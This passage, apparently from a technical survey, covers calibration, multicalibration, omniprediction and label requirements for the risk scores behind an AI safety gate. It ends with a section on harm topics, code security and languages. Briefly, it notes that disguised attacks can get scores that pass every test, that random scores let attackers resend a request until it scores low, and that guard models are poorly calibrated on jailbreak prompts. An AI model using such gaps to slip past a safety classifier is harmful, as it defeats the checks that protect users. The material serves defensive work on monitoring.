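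The theorem remains valid as a conditional statement. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false, so counting cliques could still be hard. However, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) calls the k-Clique hypothesis "dead, for good". The lower bound needs less than the well-known conjecture that the fastest known clique algorithms are optimal, because it assumes slower growth in running time. If even that weaker assumption is false, the theorem gives no bound.

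Part of the conclusion may hold under a weaker assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) proves again several bounds that once depended on ETH, assuming, roughly, that no algorithm finds k-cliques in time equal to a fixed power of n times some function of k. This assumption would probably be enough to show that no fixed power of n is sufficient for every predictor, but not how fast the power must grow.

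Dwork and colleagues have a second lower bound, which assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE and does not rely on ETH. The assumption means that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory have no fast randomised algorithm. This bound is less applicable in practice because its tolerance shrinks as cases get longer and its outcomes may take exponential time to generate.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* presents the gap between sample and oracle access as the first scientific grounds for letting auditors query a risk predictor. That formal argument is weaker now than in 2020. The translation test doesn't depend on the assumptions behind that argument, and for a safety gate it is the better reason to grant query access.

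### Forecasts under each operator's own rule

A loss can also serve as a test if the auditor compares average losses instead of rates of yes answers. Let δ_ℓ be the best rule for a loss ℓ if the scores are right. Decision outcome indistinguishability requires

E[ℓ(y, δ_ℓ(p))] ≈ E[ℓ(ŷ, δ_ℓ(p))] for every loss ℓ in a collection

The true loss matches the forecast loss for every operator who follows the best rule for their own losses. Decision calibration, as Zhao and colleagues define it, also requires the two to match when an operator uses a rule designed for someone else's losses.

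Leaving out borrowed rules makes the condition easier to meet. In the running example, the weights on the errors fall from 100 to 0 to −5 as the score rises and the gate moves from answering to review to refusing. Under any best rule, the weights never rise with the score, because a higher chance of harm can only favour actions for which harm adds less to the loss. Such weights are combinations of simple thresholds. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, prove that decision outcome indistinguishability for all bounded losses is therefore equivalent, up to constant factors, to a check at each possible threshold. They call this check proper calibration, which is close to requiring a small cutoff calibration error.

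A borrowed rule can produce weights that go up and down. In an earlier example, 100 scores were alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, with an ECE of 0.1 and a cutoff calibration error of 0.001. With those scores and losses between 0 and 1, operators who follow their own best rules get forecasts that are wrong by a few thousandths at most, but a borrowed rule with enough different actions could make the forecast wrong by 0.1.

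### Omnipredictors

Decision outcome indistinguishability doesn't compare an operator's rule with any other rule. The score of 0.008 for every request satisfies it, because the gate's forecast loss and true loss are both 80,000. But a rule that ignores the score, answers every English request and reviews all the others has a true loss of 36,000 + 10,000 = 46,000. Its forecast loss, calculated from the scores, is 72,000 + 10,000 = 82,000, so it looks slightly worse than the gate's rule even though it is much better.

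Preventing this requires accurate forecasts for the competing rules too. Okoroafor and colleagues use a second condition, hypothesis outcome indistinguishability:

E[ℓ(y, h(x))] ≈ E[ℓ(ŷ, h(x))] for every loss ℓ and every rule h in a class H

Here h chooses an action based on the case itself. The condition is a form of multiaccuracy, because the error in the forecast is again a weighted average of y − p, with weights that depend on the action h chooses. For the language rule, the weight is 100 on English requests and 0 on the rest. The scores predict 720 harmful English requests, but there are only 360. At a weight of 100, that gap of 360 accounts for the whole error of 36,000.

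A score that meets both conditions with tolerance ε is an omnipredictor for H. For every loss in the collection, following the score does at least as well as the best rule in H, apart from a difference of at most 2ε. The proof, which Okoroafor and colleagues credit to earlier work by Gopalan and others, is short:

1. The true loss of the operator's own rule is at most its forecast loss plus ε, by decision outcome indistinguishability.
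2. Its forecast loss is no higher than that of h, because the operator's rule is the best one if the scores are right.
3. The forecast loss of h is at most its true loss plus ε, by hypothesis outcome indistinguishability.

The score of 0.008 fails at the third step. After the corrections in the last section, the score is 0.004 for English requests and 0.044 for the others, so the gate's own rule becomes the same as the language rule.

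Omniprediction matters when one score serves several products with different losses, or when losses change after training. The table compares the two versions of the score as the loss from a miss varies. Review still has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 5.

| Loss from a miss | Gate answers below | 0.008 for every request | Loss | 0.004 for English, 0.044 for the rest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
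| 20 | 0.05 | answer all | 16,000 | answer all | 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | answer all | 80,000 | answer English, review the rest | 46,000 |
| 200 | 0.005 | review all | 100,000 | answer English, review the rest | 82,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | review all | 100,000 | review all | 100,000 |

If the loss from a miss was 20 when the system launched, the operator would have found nothing wrong with the single score. If the company later decided a miss was five times as bad, it would move the threshold to 0.01, and using the same score would cause an avoidable loss of 34,000. With the corrected scores, the operator would only have to move the threshold, without retraining anything.

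This assumes the products receive the same mix of requests. If they don't, the product must be one of the features the competing rules can use. An operator with a single gate and fixed losses needs both conditions only for that one loss.

The first omnipredictors relied on multicalibration. The newer approach needs calibration only over the whole population, in the weaker threshold form, along with accurate averages for the competing rules. As a result, learning an omnipredictor can take almost as little data as learning the best rule for one loss.

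### Errors that pass every test

All these guarantees depend on the choice of tests. Suppose half of all cases are certain to be harmful and the other half certain to be harmless, but no test in the collection can tell the two halves apart better than chance. Scoring every case 0.5 then passes, although each score is off by 0.5. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would detect. Well-disguised attacks on a safety gate could likewise get scores near the base rate that pass every test in use.

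New information can reveal errors in such a score. If the operator adds each account's history to the description of a request, tests that use the history may separate attacks from ordinary requests. The operator can then resume correcting the existing score. Dwork and colleagues show that the corrections must eventually end, because each substantial one brings the score closer to the true probabilities.

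A score may also pass because the tests are weak, since it only has to be as informative as the rules it competes with. The base-rate score is even an omnipredictor if H contains only the rules "answer everything", "review everything" and "refuse everything", because it leads each operator to the best of the three. It stops being one once H includes a rule that uses the language of a request to reduce the loss.

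The guarantees also don't determine the probability for an individual case. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for tomorrow, such as 60 percent and 30 percent. Each is right on average over the days on which it gives that forecast, and the two sets of days differ. Two safety scores could likewise pass the same tests but lead a gate to different decisions on the same request, answering it with one score and reviewing it with the other.

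Small errors can add up across tests. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example of this. In a version with 100 equally common scores, from 0.01 to 1, the harm rate at each score is correct, and for each score a group contains exactly the harmful cases with that score. Each group makes up at most 1 percent of all cases, so no test about a single group has an advantage above 0.005, but anyone who knew all the groups could identify every harmful case.

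They define a stricter form of multicalibration that finds the worst group at each score separately and then averages the results, which gives an error of about 0.33 in this example. An auditor could also add a single test that checks whether a case is both harmful and in any of these groups. This is true of 50.5 percent of cases with real outcomes and about 34 percent with simulated ones.

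## How many labelled cases does each guarantee need?

An operator who wants one of these guarantees may have to use labelled cases either to estimate how far an existing score falls short of it or to build a new score that meets it. These two tasks can need very different numbers of labels. For example, building a calibrated score takes few labels, but no fixed number of labels is enough to measure the exact ECE of every score.

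### Why exact ECE can't be measured

Suppose a perfectly calibrated score is spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Its ECE and its CDL, the largest swap regret over all bounded decision tasks, are both zero. Bairaktari and colleagues use this example to show why the values computed from a sample differ. No two cases in the sample have the same score, so each score comes with a single outcome, 0 or 1. With hindsight, a user could replace every score with its outcome and always be right. If the payoff is 1 minus the squared error, the apparent regret is the average of (p − y)², which is at least 1/9 because every score is at least 1/3 away from both outcomes. The expected apparent regret is 0.24 at any sample size.

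ECE computed in the same way would average 0.48. When harm is rare, the error is smaller but just as misleading. If 0.5 percent of requests are harmful and no two requests have the same score, a perfectly calibrated score can have a sample ECE of about 0.01. The avoidable loss in the running example is at most 200 · ECE, so this sample ECE would suggest an avoidable loss of up to 2 per request, twice the loss from reviewing everything.

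*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that no estimator can avoid this problem for a version of ECE that averages the squared gaps. If the score can take any value in some interval around c, every estimator has an average error of at least c(1 − c)/2 for some distribution of cases, however large the sample. For example, suppose all scores are very close to 0.5. In one distribution, every case is a coin flip, so the scores are right and the squared gap is 0. In another, each score value has a fixed outcome, 0 for half of the values and 1 for the rest, so the squared gap is 0.25. If no score repeats, samples from the two distributions look the same, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them.

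The second world is implausible, because the rate of harm would have to jump up and down between neighbouring scores. Chatterjee and Barber therefore treat cases with neighbouring scores as if they had the same score. They sort the cases by score, multiply each case's y − p by that of the next case, and average the products. If the score is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel. If the score is too low or too high over some range, the products there average roughly the square of the gap between the score and the true rate of harm. This estimate, called rankECE, needs no bins. Its average never exceeds the true squared ECE, and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of labels and V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap as the score rises from 0 to 1.

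For rare harms, the general guarantee on the noise in rankECE is still too weak. In the rare-harm example, where 1 percent of requests have a score of 0.005 but a harm rate of 0.05, the squared ECE is 0.01 × 0.045², or about 0.00002. Even with a million labels, the guarantee only puts the estimate within about 0.003 of its average, a margin more than 100 times the squared ECE.

### Measures that a sample can estimate

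Other measures can be estimated because they require less than ECE does. Binned ECE has error from both rounding and noise. With m bins, rounding changes each score by up to 1/m. Each bin has about T/m of the T labels, so its harm rate has noise of about √(m/T). More bins reduce the rounding error but increase the noise. The best compromise is about T^(1/3) bins, which gives a total error of about T^(−1/3). With a million labels, that is about 100 bins, and the lowest, from 0 to 0.01, would cover the entire answer region of the running example's gate.

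Smooth calibration error is the largest average of w(p) · (y − p) over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change by more than the score does. These weights can't jump at a threshold, so the error stays small when scores are slightly on the wrong side of one, even if a gate there gets every case wrong. Its square root limits swap regret for users who respond to the score in a suitable way, but taking the root magnifies the noise.

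The table compares these measures using the rates from Bairaktari and colleagues. The error is roughly how much miscalibration a perfectly calibrated score can appear to have. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measure | Adjustments it protects against | Error with T labels | Labels for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE and CDL | all | does not shrink | no number is enough |
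| Binned ECE | all, if users round the score | T^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Cutoff calibration error | monotone ones | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Smooth calibration error | no direct protection | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | all, with a suitable response | T^(−1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| Soft-binned CDL | all, if users round the score | about T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

Rossellini and colleagues introduced cutoff calibration error, the largest weighted error over any interval of scores, and showed that it can be estimated from relatively few labelled cases. But Bairaktari and colleagues prove that to get full protection by transforming it, an operator would have to raise it to a power of 2/3 or less, and estimating the result takes at least as many labelled cases as binned ECE.

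### How soft binning works

Soft-binned CDL is the measure that Bairaktari and colleagues propose. It combines full protection with nearly the best possible rate. An evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Choose a grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, where m is a power of two.
2. Round each score at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original score. With m = 128, a score of 0.005 goes up to 1/128 with probability 0.64 and down to 0 with probability 0.36.
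3. For each grid point j/m, find the share π_j of cases that land there and the share q_j of those cases that are harmful.
4. For each pair of neighbouring grid points i/m and (i + 1)/m, imagine a threshold between them. Add up the errors that put a harm rate on the wrong side of it, and take the largest total over all i:

SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j ≤ i} π_j · max(q_j − (i + 1)/m, 0) + Σ_{j > i} π_j · max(i/m − q_j, 0) ]

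5. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each grid, take the larger of SCDL_m and 1/m, and report the smallest of these values.

Because of step 4, estimating the measure takes fewer labelled cases than estimating binned ECE. In binned ECE, noise in every bin adds to the total error. With this measure, if the score is calibrated, noise matters only in bins where the harm rate is close enough to the threshold for noise to push the estimate across it. Only about a √(m/T) fraction of the bins are that close, and each has an error of about √(m/T), so the total is about m/T. The evaluator can then use about √T bins instead of T^(1/3), which gives an overall error of about T^(−1/2). Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with full protection can do better, up to logarithmic factors.

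Uncalibrated scores need Step 5 because their harm rates can be on the wrong side of a threshold in many bins at once, so more of the noise counts. SCDL_m rises with m while 1/m falls, so balancing the two automatically gives a badly calibrated score a coarser grid.

The guarantee holds only for users who round scores in the same way before they act. If the measure is at most α, they use the grid for which α lies between 1/m and 2/m, and their swap regret is at most 4α when payoffs range from 0 to 1. For α = 0.01, m is 128. A score of 0.012 would then round down to 0.0078 about 46 percent of the time, and the request would be answered, although the original gate would always send it to review. Rounding every score down avoids the randomness and keeps the guarantee, but a tiny change in the scores can then make the measure jump.

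An α of 0.01 is also too large to be useful for the running example. Because a miss has a loss of 100, the bound of 4α allows a regret of 4 per request. Lowering that regret to 1, the loss from reviewing everything, requires an α of 0.0025 and about 160,000 labels, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

In most experimental settings, soft-binned CDL had the lowest variance of the measures tested. Unlike cutoff calibration error, it also continued to track swap regret when the best adjustment was not monotone.

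### Richer adjustments need more labels

An evaluator who doesn't want users to round can limit the adjustments instead. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows how the number of labels needed depends on which adjustments are allowed. Each allowed adjustment, combined with a threshold, divides the scores into two sets. Let d be the VC dimension of these divisions, the largest number of scores they can separate in every possible way. About d/ε² labels are enough to estimate the avoidable loss to within ε, and at least about √d are necessary even to tell a perfectly calibrated score from a very bad one.

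For monotone adjustments, every division is a single cutoff, so d is 1. If the adjusted score may be high on up to r separate intervals, d is 2r. A rule against disguised attacks that sends cases with the lowest and middle scores to review needs only two intervals, so checking for it takes a few times as many labels as checking cutoffs.

Allowing every smooth adjustment makes the loss impossible to estimate. Even if adjustments can change no faster than the score does, they can move slightly above and below a threshold in any pattern. They can therefore separate any number of scores in every possible way, so d is infinite. Smooth calibration error avoids this problem because it uses smooth functions only as weights and never compares them with a threshold.

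### Building a calibrated score

Building a calibrated score takes only about 1/ε² labels, because the operator can estimate the base rate and assign it to every request. Someone checking an existing score can't reduce it to a single value this way and has to test the values it already uses.

Multicalibration rules out this shortcut. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates an ECE for each group, weighting the gap at each score by the share of all cases that are in the group and have that score, and defines the multicalibration error as the largest of these ECEs. The paper proves that about 1/ε³ labels are necessary and sufficient to bring this error down to ε if the number of groups grows, even very slowly, as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, plain calibration therefore needs about 10,000 labels and multicalibration about 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the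 same error measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues was guaranteed to reach ε with about 1/ε⁷ labels, or 10¹⁴ in this example.

For a fixed number of groups and a small enough ε, the operator can use fewer labels than the general method by estimating the harm rate separately in each cell. A cell is a set of cases that belong to exactly the same groups. With |G| groups there are at most 2^|G| cells, so this takes about 2^|G|/ε² labels. At ε = 0.01, this is fewer than the general method needs for up to six groups but not for seven.

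Protecting a small group requires a small ε. In the two-language example, the weighted error was 0.0036. An ε of that size requires about 150,000 labels with one cell for each language, or about 21 million at the general rate.

### A staircase that forces the cost

The proof that 1/ε³ labels are necessary uses an artificial set of cases that a multicalibrated score can't simplify. The set has m equally common types of case, where m is roughly 1/ε. Harm rates rise in steps from one type to the next, but a hidden code shifts each rate slightly up or down. The harm rates under two different codes differ by at least about 1/m on average.

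Combinations of a few groups can approximate any division of the staircase into a lower and an upper part. For any score, the types whose true rate is below it form the lower part, so every important error shows up in some group. A multicalibrated score must therefore be close to the true rate for nearly every type, and anyone who has it can read the hidden code from it.

Learning the code requires detecting a shift of about 1/m at each type, which takes about m² labels. With m types, the total is about m³, or 1/ε³. At ε = 0.01, that is about 100 types with 10,000 labels each. The lower bound applies to the worst case, and a real score with simpler errors may need far fewer labels.

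### Outcome indistinguishability on the same scale

The number of labelled cases needed for outcome indistinguishability depends on the number of tests. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, consider tests with sample access, which take a case, its score and one outcome as input. For a collection A of these tests, they prove that about log|A|/ε² labelled cases are enough to build a score on which no test has an advantage above ε. For a thousand tests and ε = 0.01, this is about 70,000 cases, ignoring constants. Dwork and colleagues originally needed a number of cases proportional to 1/ε⁴.

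Multicalibration is a special case of this guarantee, yet it needs 1/ε³ labels because ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps, whether scores are too high or too low. To express this sum as a test, the auditor has to guess the direction of the error at every score. With about 1/ε different scores, there are 2^(1/ε) possible patterns of error directions for each group, and each pattern is a separate test. The logarithm of the number of tests is about 1/ε + log|G|, which gives (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² labels. An auditor with a short list of questions about known score ranges needs far fewer tests and avoids the extra factor of 1/ε.

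By the same reasoning, about (log K)/ε² labels are enough for decision calibration of one known gate with K actions, because there are only K action regions to test. Covering every threshold adds only a logarithmic term, because about 1/ε thresholds can represent all of them. An omnipredictor must also predict average harm accurately for the rules it competes with, which adds the logarithm of the number of tests that represent those rules and losses. Gates that distinguish several kinds of harm need more labels.

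A collection of tests can also be infinite. For tests that don't see the score, *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces the logarithm of the number of tests with the fat-shattering dimension, a version of VC dimension for functions with values between 0 and 1. The paper also shows that the operator's prior knowledge can matter as much as the number of tests. If the operator knows that a particular half of the cases is harmless, a huge collection of tests about that half needs no labels, but the same collection applied to the other half may need very many.

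In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study a compromise in which the score is calibrated overall and its average matches the average outcome in each group. This is enough for many uses of multicalibration. The table compares it with the other guarantees for a moderate number of groups or tests.

| Guarantee | What ε measures | Labels needed to build | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
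| Decision calibration for one known gate | largest error in an action region | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Plain calibration | ECE | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Outcome indistinguishability | largest error on any test | log\|A\|/ε² | 10,000 × log\|A\| |
| Omniprediction | loss beyond that of the best competing rule | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibration plus multiaccuracy | the larger of ECE and the worst group's average error | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
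| Multicalibration, few fixed groups | largest ECE of any group, weighted by its share | 2^\|G\|/ε² | 10,000 × 2^\|G\| |
| Multicalibration, growing number of groups | the same | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

All these figures assume independent cases from a fixed distribution. If an adversary chooses the outcomes, even plain calibration is more expensive.

### Random scores

The 1/ε^(5/2) rate applies only if the score may be partly random, so that the same request can get different scores at different times. Lu, Noarov and Roth prove that a fixed score needs about 1/ε^(8/3) labels, or roughly 215,000 at ε = 0.01. For multicalibration, the algorithms with the best rate also used random scores until Noarov and Roth found an algorithm with fixed scores that needs no more labels than those did.

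Noarov and Roth note that randomness complicates audits and can give two identical people different predictions. In a safety gate, it also lets attackers simply resend a request until it gets a low score.

Removing the randomness can ruin a score's calibration. In an example from Noarov and Roth, two kinds of case are equally common, one always harmless and the other always harmful. The harmless kind gets a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and the harmful kind gets the reverse. This random score is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases scored 1/3 are harmful and two thirds of those scored 2/3 are. But if the operator draws one score for each kind and keeps it, the ECE is at least 1/6. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the harm rate of cases that recur in the data and allowing only scores close to that estimate. The more often a case recurs, the less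 its score can vary at random.

### When auditing is harder than learning

These methods have to list every group, which is impossible for groups such as all small decision trees over an account's features. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers algorithms that can only call a standard learning routine to find the group that best fits some weighted data. About d/ε³ labels are enough, where d is the VC dimension of the groups, and the result can be a fixed score if the possible inputs can be put in order. The best earlier algorithms of this kind needed about 1/ε⁷.

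An algorithm that lists the groups, or a smaller set that approximates them, needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 2 million, compared with 100 million for one that calls the learning routine. Okoroafor proves that once d is at least about 1/ε, this difference is unavoidable for algorithms that make a reasonable number of calls to the routine.

If someone else's score takes m different values, about (d + m)/ε² labels are enough to estimate its multicalibration error, but the calculation may take far too long because the auditor has to find the worst group and the direction of the error at each score simultaneously. Okoroafor shows that even a rough estimate is NP-hard to compute for some collections of groups that the learning routine can search quickly. For those collections, building a multicalibrated score is computationally easier than measuring the error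 of an existing one.

An auditor who accepts less precision can estimate the error with fewer than 4m calls to the routine, where m is the number of values the score takes. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is right to within a factor of √m, so for a score with 100 values the true error could be up to ten times larger or smaller than the estimate. If the list of groups is short, the auditor can check each one, which removes the difficulty.

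Noise remains a problem even then. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) tests models on simulated peer reviews and loans, for which the true probabilities are known. With 53 groups in one simulation and 45 in the other, even the true probabilities, whose real multicalibration error is zero, had a positive estimated error at every sample size tried. The measure of Guy and colleagues corrects for this kind of noise.

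### Labelling the cases near the threshold

The general rates require very many labels when harms are rare. In the rare-harm example, the error in the answer region is 0.00045. Measuring it to within 0.00045 takes about 4.9 million labels by the 1/ε² rule, nearly five times the number of requests.

The rule is pessimistic here because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as a coin flip, while harmful requests are rare, so their number varies little. A random sample of 30,000 requests would contain about 45 harmful ones, compared with the 31 that the scores predict. The difference is a little over two standard deviations. But only 300 of the 30,000 labels would be for requests with the wrong score.

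Sampling only requests with that score takes far fewer labels. Among 200 requests scored 0.005, the operator would find about ten harmful ones, when a correct score would mean one on average. If the score were correct, the chance of finding ten or more would be about one in ten million. Finding ten also gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.024 to 0.090 for the rate of harmful requests. The whole interval is above the gate's threshold of 0.01, so the operator can safely move these requests to review.

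For the other 990,000 requests, scored 0.001, the operator can label a random sample of 300. If none are harmful, which is the most likely result, the harm rate is below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, and answering is the right action. About 500 labels can therefore determine the right action for all million requests, because the operator only needs to know whether each harm rate is above or below the threshold.

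Forecasting the loss takes more labels. With only the 300 labels, the rate at the lower score could be 0.001 or 0.009, so the loss from answering could be 99,000 or nine times as much. Estimating a rate of 0.001 to within about 20 percent takes around 25,000 labelled requests, about 25 of which would be harmful.

Deciding whether to answer or review also takes more labels when the rate is close to the threshold. Telling a rate of 0.008 from 0.01 takes about 8,000 labels, but the choice then matters less, because answering at 0.008 instead of reviewing saves only 0.2 per request.

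The operator may not know in advance which scores are suspect. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that random samples give noisy estimates when errors are rare. Its method divides the cases into score bands, takes labels from every band, and within each band favours the cases most likely to be errors. Sampling from every band protects the estimate if the scores are miscalibrated. To estimate a rate for all traffic, the operator must weight each label to correct for the case's chance of being chosen.

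Another approach uses the labels collected so far to choose which cases to label next. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) proposes estimating each unlabelled case's calibration error from the labelled cases and labelling those with the highest estimates first, using the model's uncertainty to break ties. Choosing by uncertainty alone would work poorly in the running example, because it favours scores near 0.5, where the gate reviews every request anyway.

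Both approaches search for problems, so they will sometimes find an apparent problem by chance. An operator who picks the worst of 50 score bands should draw new labels from that band before changing the gate. The same check works for groups. In the two-language example, 200 labelled requests in the other language would include about nine harmful ones, compared with the 1.6 the score predicts.

### Wrong labels

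So far the labels have been correct, but reviewers make mistakes, and for rare harms a small share of mistakes can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose reviewers mark a fraction a of harmless requests as harmful and a fraction b of harmful requests as harmless. If the true harm rate is q, the observed rate is

observed rate = a + (1 − a − b) · q

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, a true rate of 0.001 becomes an observed rate of 0.0109, which is above the threshold of 0.01. An operator who trusts the labels would therefore send all 990,000 low-scoring requests to review, for a loss of 990,000 instead of 99,000. More labels would only make the operator more certain of the wrong answer. At the suspect score, the true rate of 0.05 becomes 0.0545, so the operator still reviews those requests.

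If a and b are known, the operator can solve the formula for q, but a has to be known accurately. If a is 0.012 and the operator assumes 0.01, the formula gives a q of 0.0032 instead of 0.001. Measuring a to within 0.001 would take about 10,000 requests already known to be harmless.

Asking a second reviewer to check every request marked as harmful is easier, because these make up only about 1 percent of the sample. If the two reviewers make independent mistakes, they both mark only 1 in 10,000 harmless requests as harmful. The observed rate at the lower score then falls to 0.0009, close to the true rate, although the two reviewers together miss 19 percent of harmful requests. The method fails if both reviewers misread the same requests, for instance because the policy is unclear.

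Language models can label many more cases than people can, but their errors are harder to predict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human-labelled cases with a larger set labelled only by a model. Because the model may make more mistakes when it is less confident, the method can also group cases by the model's confidence and fit each group separately. Each group then gets only a share of the human labels.

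Some operators have no ordinary labels at all, only a collection of known harmful requests and a log of unlabelled traffic. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that these can be enough to check calibration within groups. For a given group and score band,

error = π · (share of harmful requests that are in the group and band) − (average over all traffic of p, counting requests outside the group and band as 0)

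where π is the share of all requests that are harmful. With n harmful and n unlabelled requests, the largest error over all groups and bands is accurate to about √(log(|G| · |W|)/n), where |W| is the number of bands. In their experiments, such estimates could closely follow those from full labels. Two unlabelled collections are enough if their shares of harmful cases differ and are both known.

In the rare-harm example, π is 0.00149, and 500 of the 1,490 harmful requests have a score of 0.005. The first term is therefore 0.0005 and the second is 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, which gives the correct error of 0.00045. But the operator has to know π, which is hard to estimate when harm is rare. The known harmful requests also have to be representative of all harmful ones. If they come only from requests that the gate flagged, none will have a score of 0.005. The first term is then zero, and the formula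 makes the score look too high when it is ten times too low.

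## Which groups and which errors matter most?

An operator needs labels for every group it wants to protect, so it has to decide which groups are worth labeling. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. A group is externally important if people need reliable scores for it in its own right, as they do for requests about biological weapons. A group is internally important if including it exposes errors that don't show up in the other groups. Few people would ask for a guarantee about long requests, but if a score's errors are concentrated there, correcting them also improves the score elsewhere.

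### Criteria for choosing groups

The clearest reason to give a group its own calibration guarantee is that a miss would cause severe harm. But the operator also needs evidence that the group's errors differ from those in other cases, ideally even after ordinary recalibration, because a single correction for all cases already repairs the errors they share.

The gate must also identify the group before it acts, and the group must contain enough examples to label. At the running example's threshold of 0.01, about 300 labels per group can be enough. An operator with ten harm topics and twelve languages has 22 groups, and each label counts towards both a topic and a language. Protecting every combination of topic and language would require 120 groups and about 36,000 labels, so it makes sense to add a combination only where there is evidence of a problem.

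### Harm topics and code

Harm topics meet these criteria well. A miss about nerve agents is worse than a miss about insults, and a classifier can usually tell a request's topic. Errors also differ between topics. Fedorova and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to score whether responses in BeaverTails were unsafe, and grouped the requests by topic. The average squared gap between the score and the frequency of unsafe responses was 0.047 across topics but 0.552 in the worst one, or a typical gap of 0.74. Multicalibration by topic reduced the worst figure to 0.068.

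For code, the setting may matter as much as the topic. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested three models by asking them to write code and then state the probability that it was secure. Code counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and a known attack on it failed. The study defines false trust as the share of all outputs that were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

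| Model | ECE, single functions | ECE, whole repositories | False trust, single functions | False trust, whole repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.70 | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.16 | 0.72 | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.24 | 0.73 | 9.0% | 73.9% |

This group is practical because a gate can easily tell whether code belongs to a larger repository. The size of the difference is less certain. Elsewhere, the same study reports false trust of 34, 18 and 38 percent for single functions. The repository tasks also asked for repairs to known vulnerabilities in four programming languages, while the single functions were new Python code. Siddiq and colleagues attribute 45 to 82 percent of the increase in ECE to patches that failed to build, which they counted as insecure.

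Code that passes its functional tests is another useful group. When Siddiq and colleagues kept only the single functions that passed, ECE fell by 31 to 39 percent, but this discarded 46 to 86 percent of the outputs, depending on the model.

### Languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* measured calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages. The table shows results for some of these models on a translated version of MMLU in 15 languages.

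| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English. The gap was small for Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages, and larger for its predecessor Qwen2.5, whose data covers 29. So an operator can't assume that a language gap found in one model exists in another.

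"Not English" is also too broad to be a useful group. LLaMA3's ECE was 10.5 percent in Portuguese, 33.1 percent in Arabic and 41.9 percent in Chinese. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language, so a correction that helps one model would make the other's calibration worse.

These were multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and the score was the model's confidence in its answer. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) also includes safety questions. Across 25 models and 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. On reasoning tasks, the two fell equally. On safety questions in Swahili, however, confidence rose by 11.6 points relative to accuracy. Evidence like this justifies protecting a combination, in this case a language and a topic.

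Reusing the temperature fitted in English overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident in the other languages. Labels from those languages can help. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which multilingual calibration examples partly reduced the errors.

### Attacks and the model being judged

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. On ordinary prompts, the average ECE of verdict confidence ranged from 14.4 percent for WildGuard to 28.5 percent for the original Llama Guard. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, the six guards that can judge prompts had ECEs between 34.9 and 69.3 percent, with an average of 50.8 percent. On the responses to those prompts, all nine guards had lower ECEs, between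 12.1 and 30.8 percent. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary prompts reduced the average for jailbreak prompts only to 49.1 percent.

These figures probably overstate the miscalibration. Llama Guard's ECE was 68.1 percent on one of the ordinary benchmarks, but that benchmark contains only harmful prompts. ECE on such a set measures calibration within a single true class, and a score that is perfectly calibrated overall can still do badly on that measure. ECE on jailbreaks has the same problem, because jailbreaks are nearly always attempts to obtain something harmful.

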